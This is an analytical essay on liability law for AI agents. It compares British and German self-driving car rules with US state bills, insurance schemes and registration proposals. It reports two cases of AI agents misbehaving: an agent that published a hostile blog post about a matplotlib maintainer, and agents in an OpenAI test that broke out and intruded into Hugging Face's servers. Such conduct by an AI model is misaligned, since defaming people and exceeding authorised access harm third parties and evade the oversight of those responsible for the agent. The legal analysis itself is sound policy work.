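| LLVM | The human contributor must review it and is fully accountable for it |
| Linux kernel | The human who submits it takes full responsibility, and an AI agent may not sign the required legal statement |
| Fedora | The contributor is responsible for it |
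| Gentoo | Forbidden |
| QEMU | Maintainers decline it |
| NetBSD | Presumed to have copyright problems, and needs written approval |

The first three policies require a person to question. Under the others, maintainers can reject the code without knowing who sent it. Neither kind of policy would have done much about the blog post, because the agent published it outside the project.

GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, lets people set up accounts for machines but holds them responsible for what those accounts do. Under this rule, someone was responsible for the agent's conduct on the site, but Shambaugh did not know who. To sue for defamation, he might first have needed a court order requiring GitHub or a model company to identify the account holder, who might have given them only a disposable email address.

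Road law has the same problem with drivers who flee, as one did in the Cruise crash. It deals with them through number plates and, where those fail, insurance against uninsured drivers. AI agents have no general equivalent of either.

### Three problems that people call a "gap"

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to run the test, and few rules governed how it supervised the agents. Several laws might apply after the intrusion, but none of them required a monitor on 8 July. Filling this gap would require a duty that begins when a company runs a capable agent, whether or not it plans to release the model.

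**A rule applies, but nobody can identify the person who broke it.** Making the matplotlib agent's owner strictly liable wouldn't help Shambaugh, because he still wouldn't know whom to sue. Companies that provide accounts or models could verify their customers' identities, but that would reduce every customer's privacy and wouldn't cover a model running on someone's own computer. A compensation fund could pay victims even if nobody found the owner, but it wouldn't stop the agent.

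A law can hold a company liable for harm it couldn't have prevented. Suppose every company whose model powered the matplotlib agent had to pay for the harm caused by the blog post. If the agent's owner had divided the work among three companies' models, one company might have seen only a request to edit a post about a rejected contribution, which it would have had no reason to refuse. Making that company pay could still be a reasonable way to compensate Shambaugh, but it would do little to prevent similar posts.

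The Hugging Face intrusion isn't an example of this third problem. OpenAI could have monitored the test, and it would have had more reason to do so if it had expected to pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

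## Laws and proposals that make one company answerable

Some laws on automated driving establish who must answer for what a car does before it is allowed on the road. Britain and Germany have both passed such laws, though neither makes one company answerable for everything.

### Britain's two responsible companies

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The transport secretary can then authorise it for particular places and conditions. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps passing the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name appears in a public register.

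Some authorised cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could take over the driving. While the system drives, that person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. They must still be sober and qualified to drive, pay any tolls, and answer for where the car has stopped if they leave it there.

The immunity normally ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so in time. Suppose the car gives ten seconds' warning and the person is asleep. The car must keep driving safely for those ten seconds and then deal safely with the lack of response, for example by pulling over. If it runs a red light instead, the person keeps the immunity.

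The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or George McGee in Florida, because both had the job of watching the road, and a system that needs someone to watch it doesn't meet the test for self-driving.

A car with nobody in charge needs a second responsible party, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". "Oversight company" is a clearer name, because the software does the driving. The company has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, running a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

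The Act therefore recreates the split between design and operation, with a different company responsible for each. If the software doesn't recognise a school bus, the self-driving entity appears to be at fault. If the car signals for help and a remote assistant gives the wrong answer, as happened in Austin, the oversight company appears to be at fault. If the signal comes too late for the assistant to help, each company can blame the other.

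This is still an improvement on the old split, because the government vets both companies in advance and can withdraw permission from either. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport expects some organisations to hold both roles, so sometimes there will be only one company to deal with.

Under the Act, a single traffic infraction, such as running a red light, gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or restrict a car's authorisation, and nobody has to prove that the company intended it. The government can also fine the company or order it to fix the problem. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes another tool, the redress notice, for cases where a company has broken a regulatory requirement and road users have suffered loss, damage or "annoyance". For someone with a small loss, that may be more useful than a right to sue.

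The Act imposes a duty of candour by making it a crime for either company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it must provide. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. The rules can require each company to nominate someone to be responsible for the information, and that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions.

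Under a British-style rule, Cruise would have had to prove that it took proper care to tell California officials about the 2023 dragging, and a poor internet connection would have been a weak defence.

Most of this is not yet in effect. As of December 2026 the immunity protects nobody, because the transport secretary can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government was consulting on a draft until 9 September. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

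The Act's permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but they used the older licensing system for private hire cars. That system requires a licensed driver who stays legally responsible for the whole journey, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). No company had by then completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

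### Paying the victim before settling the blame

An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

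This would solve most of the problem for the owner of the car at the red light. The owner would get the money for the bumper, and the insurer would decide whether a dispute with the manufacturer is worthwhile.

The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. A policy can also exclude the policyholder's own injuries if they resulted from altering the software or ignoring an update the policyholder should have known was critical to safety. These limits give owners a reason to take the few precautions they still control.

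Making insurers pay first helps victims more reliably than it improves cars. If insurers rarely recover the money from manufacturers, the cost stays in owners' premiums, which only weakly influence design. The rule has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to cars that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving, and it doesn't cover the supervised taxis in London.

German law places liability on the vehicle's "keeper", usually the owner or the company that runs it. For more than a century, keepers have had to pay for harm their vehicles cause, with few exceptions, whether or not the driver made a mistake. The keeper must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Because this liability never depended on a driver's fault, it also applies to vehicles without a driver.

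In 2017 Germany raised the limits on a keeper's strict liability for automated driving to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, double the ordinary limits. A 2021 law then allowed cars without drivers in approved areas, provided each has a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes.

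The technical supervisor has an easier job than the driver of a Level 2 car, because nobody has to watch the road continuously. The car must recognise when it needs help and be able to stop safely while it waits. The manufacturer must show the federal authority that the car is safe, and the keeper must maintain it and arrange the supervision. These rules, which are in force, divide the work among several parties, but an injured pedestrian can still make a single claim to one insurer.

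### Six proposals and two cases

Legislators, researchers and others have suggested similar rules for AI. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833, 2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, 2026) would make developers pay for some harm that no user caused. The Hugging Face intrusion and the anonymous matplotlib agent are good tests of these two bills and four other proposals.

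| Proposal | Who answers | What the claimant must prove | Hugging Face | The matplotlib agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York A8833 | The developer of a very large model | A human who did the same would be liable, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated it | Doubtful, because OpenAI was also the user | No help with defamation |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | The developer or fine-tuner of any AI system | Much the same, but no user or intermediary was negligent | Doubtful for the same reason | No help with defamation |
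| Strict liability for whoever runs the agent | The company or person running it | The agent caused a loss that the law covers | OpenAI pays | The owner owes money, but nobody can find them |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of whoever runs the agent | The policy covers the loss | The insurer pays | Only a fund for uninsured agents could pay |
| Registration | The company or person on the register | Nothing, since the register only identifies them | Faster identification at best | Useful only if the owner registered |
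| Treating the agent's conduct as the company's own | Whoever runs the model | A human who did the same would have broken the law | The law treats OpenAI as the intruder | Depends on what each model knew |

A New York bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer would have to pay, however careful it had been, if the model injured a non-user by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A court would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind a person acting that way would have had, and the developer couldn't argue in defense that AI systems can't have one.

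The bills are meant to fill a real gap. In What's Up Newp, a local news site, the sponsors of an earlier Rhode Island version described harm that a user neither intended nor could have foreseen. The victim has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

Developers would have two defences. One applies if the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The other covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than the user expected but not in a way that would make a human liable. For example, the developer of an AI tax agent that missed an obscure rule might have this defence if a competent accountant could have missed it too.

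The Hugging Face case shows a flaw in the drafting. Hugging Face could easily meet the first condition, because a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But it would also have to show that the model's user couldn't reasonably have anticipated the conduct, and the user was OpenAI. On a literal reading, OpenAI could avoid strict liability by arguing that it should have anticipated the conduct because the agents had escaped before.

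A court might well refuse to read the bill that way. The argument would also establish most of a negligence claim for Hugging Face, though that claim would still face the usual difficulty with purely financial loss. The drafters seem to have assumed that the developer would never be the user. They could fix the flaw by referring to "a user other than the developer".

Neither bill would help Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, much, because both exclude defamation, probably his best claim over the agent's blog post. If the agent had deleted his files instead, he could at least have sued a developer with money. But without knowing who the agent's owner was, he would have had to prove what the owner intended or could have anticipated.

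Rhode Island's bill is broader in most respects. It has no size threshold, it treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, and it isn't limited to injuries to non-users. But its two defences are "absolute" and apply to "liability under the common law or existing statutes". A developer that skipped its safety tests could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its model had performed as well as a careful human, which would leave some victims worse off than they are now. The 2025 version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied the defences only to strict liability, which makes much more sense.

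Both bills stalled in committee. Rhode Island's House Judiciary Committee held its bill for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). BillTrack50 listed New York's bill in an Assembly committee in January, and the bill lapses when the legislative session ends this month.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed **strict liability for whoever runs an AI system** on a list of high-risk systems. The proposal would have made insurance compulsory and capped liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission didn't take it up, and instead proposed a negligence directive that it later withdrew.

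This rule would have dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion more simply than the state bills, if it covered security testing and the cost of cleaning up. OpenAI would have had to pay because it ran the agents, and nobody would have needed to ask what its staff knew in June.

It is less obvious who runs the online shop's refund agent. The shop gives it work, the software firm maintains it, and the model may run on the developer's computers. Parliament's answer was to make the company that uses the system and the company that supports it jointly liable. A customer could claim the whole loss from either company, and the two would divide it between themselves.

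With compulsory insurance, an insurer could pay Hugging Face first and argue with OpenAI's suppliers later, as under the British rule for cars. The insurance might be more valuable before any intrusion, because an insurer that would have to pay for an escape has a good reason to ask whether anyone is monitoring the test and to charge more if nobody is.

The matplotlib agent's owner would presumably not have bought insurance. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on AI companies could fund a similar body for people harmed by agents whose owners are uninsured or can't be traced. That body would have to decide which kinds of harm to compensate, since the harm done by a hostile blog post is harder to value than a physical injury such as a broken leg.

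New York Assembly Bill A03356 (2025) would require companies to register and license high-risk advanced AI systems. Registration would identify the system but not necessarily the person who set up a particular agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to tie an agent to a legal identity so that others can check who is behind it.

Hugging Face would still have had to trace the intrusion, because an agent breaking into a server won't present its registration. Registration might have worked better on the matplotlib agent, because GitHub could refuse accounts to agents without a verified owner. But the owner could have opened an ordinary account and passed the agent off as a person.

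*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, proposes that the law treat anything an AI model does as an act of whoever deploys it. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims. If an offence requires intent, a court would look for intent in the AI.

Of the six proposals, this one fits Hugging Face's problem best, because the federal computer-crime statute requires intent and a court could find that intent in the agents' own reasoning. Hugging Face could then claim its clean-up costs.

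The matplotlib case would depend on what information each model had. In the comments, the post's author compares the model to an employee and excuses the company if the model could not have realised it was committing a crime. This would probably excuse a company whose model received only a request to polish a paragraph.

The criminal part is harder to defend. One commenter says a dog's owner should pay for a bite, but that it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten someone. The author replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter says prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge OpenAI if a human employee had done the same thing once. A third replies that the employee could go to prison and would lose access to the company's computers, while nothing similar happens to a model.

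Some commenters would therefore ban a convicted model until its developer had retrained it. A ban might shut down thousands of businesses that use the same model for something harmless. The British approach to cars seems better, because a regulator can suspend permission to drive in particular conditions without proving anyone's intent. For an AI model, a regulator might suspend unsupervised security testing but still allow customer service. The British Act keeps its heaviest penalties for things that people do, such as hiding a known danger.

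### A plate, a task, a mileage and an insurer

The car laws depend on cars having number plates and on people noticing when one is missing. An AI agent's visit to a website, however, can look just like a person's. Registering agents is therefore most useful where an organisation controls access and has a reason to check, as a bank does before it allows a payment.

A car also has a bounded task. The British authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself, so an inspector knows what to test. Nobody can write a similar description for a general office agent that might book a flight and rank job applicants on the same day.

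The breadth of the task also makes the state bills harder to apply, because they compare the model with a human performing "the same function". TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, told Rhode Island legislators that no such standard exists for a general-purpose model. It is right about some cases, such as the agents in OpenAI's test, whose job resembles no human job. But a court doesn't need a detailed professional standard to decide that a security tester shouldn't break into a company that never agreed to the test.

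Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because they can count miles. The number of tasks an agent completes is a poor substitute, since approving a $20 refund and wiring $2 million each count as one task. A narrow agent can have a better measure, such as the amount of money it handles. If the shop's agent pays out $10 million in refunds a year and $20,000 of that goes to the wrong people, its error rate is 0.2%. An insurer could use that rate and adjust it if the shop raised the agent's payment limit.

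Insurers also rely on most crashes being separate events. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 million

so a bill above $13 million would be very rare. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a single fault has a 1% chance of hitting them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. Robotaxi fleets have a mild version of this problem.

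American insurers have started to limit their exposure to generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. If a law required insurance that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the AI it applied to.

A car law would fit a robot that delivers parcels on fixed routes much better than one that does whatever its owner asks around the house. The delivery robot could carry a licence plate, and the injuries it causes would be much like those from a car. But Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and automated vehicles don't cover the full range of risks from AI systems with bodies, partly because many of these systems keep learning and act with a high degree of autonomy.

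### Objections from developers and businesses

Strict liability gives a developer a financial incentive to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a $2 million precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm, a strictly liable developer saves $3 million by taking it. Under negligence, the developer has that incentive only if a court would notice that the precaution was missing. TechNet therefore gets the economics mostly backwards when it argues that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures" because a careful developer pays just as a careless one does.

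Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for problems, as a commenter on the forum post points out. A company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew about the problem gains by finding out what could go wrong.

**Small and open-weight developers.** TechNet's objection about open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, is much stronger. Under Rhode Island's bill, a developer that published a model might have to pay for injuries caused by a stranger's modified copy, even if it didn't know the copy existed. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which also opposed the bill, cited two Brown University students' medical-billing start-up as the kind of business that AI makes possible. If the students fine-tuned a model, the bill would treat them as developers and give them the same liability as Google.

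New York's $100 million threshold protects the students but not a large company that publishes its model. There is a case for making that company pay something, because it chose to release a model it can't recall or monitor. But requiring it to pay for every later injury could end the publication of large models, which would be a serious loss to researchers and to businesses that can't afford the alternatives.

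Charging whoever runs the model avoids that result, but sometimes that person has no money to pay. One commenter on the forum post expects developers to respond by publishing more models, so that other people carry the risk. The post's author instead expects businesses to prefer models that the developer runs, so that the developer carries it. Businesses with something to lose probably would, but an anonymous hobbyist wouldn't care about the risk.

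**Careless deployers.** The Business Coalition also argues that developers can't see how their customers use a model, and that deployers are often best placed to manage the risks. If the developer always paid, the shop would have less reason to set a spending limit on its refund agent, just as drivers have less reason to be careful when only the manufacturer pays.

The state bills already address this objection by exempting the developer from strict liability if the user or an intermediary was at fault. If anything, they excuse the developer too easily. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and the user's carelessness was 10% of the cause. Under ordinary rules for dividing fault, a liable developer might owe $90,000. Under Rhode Island's bill, the user's carelessness could defeat the strict liability claim entirely, leaving the victim to prove that the developer was negligent. It would be better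 to make the developer pay the victim in full and let it recover 10% from the user.

TechNet warns that the Rhode Island bill would expose companies to liability they could not predict or insure. A cap like Germany's would address much of this concern for ordinary losses, though victims would bear anything above the cap. But a cap would worsen the risk of losses too large for a company to pay, because liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose, and a cap lowers that amount.

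Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would be worth twice its cost.

American nuclear law spreads part of the loss from a major accident across the industry. Each plant's owner must buy $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor's owner must contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives the owners a reason to watch one another. There are far fewer large AI developers than American reactors, so each developer would have to contribute much more to raise the same amount.

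Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supported the earlier Rhode Island bills, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would pay for part of the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, since agents with a more harmful aim could have done much more damage. But a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, with almost no past cases to go on.

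Even perfectly estimated damages would affect the developer only after something had gone wrong and someone had sued. Britain doesn't rely on damages alone for self-driving cars. It requires authorisation before a car can drive itself and licensed oversight when it drives with nobody in charge. A similar duty to oversee AI agents would have applied to OpenAI's test before the agents reached Hugging Face.
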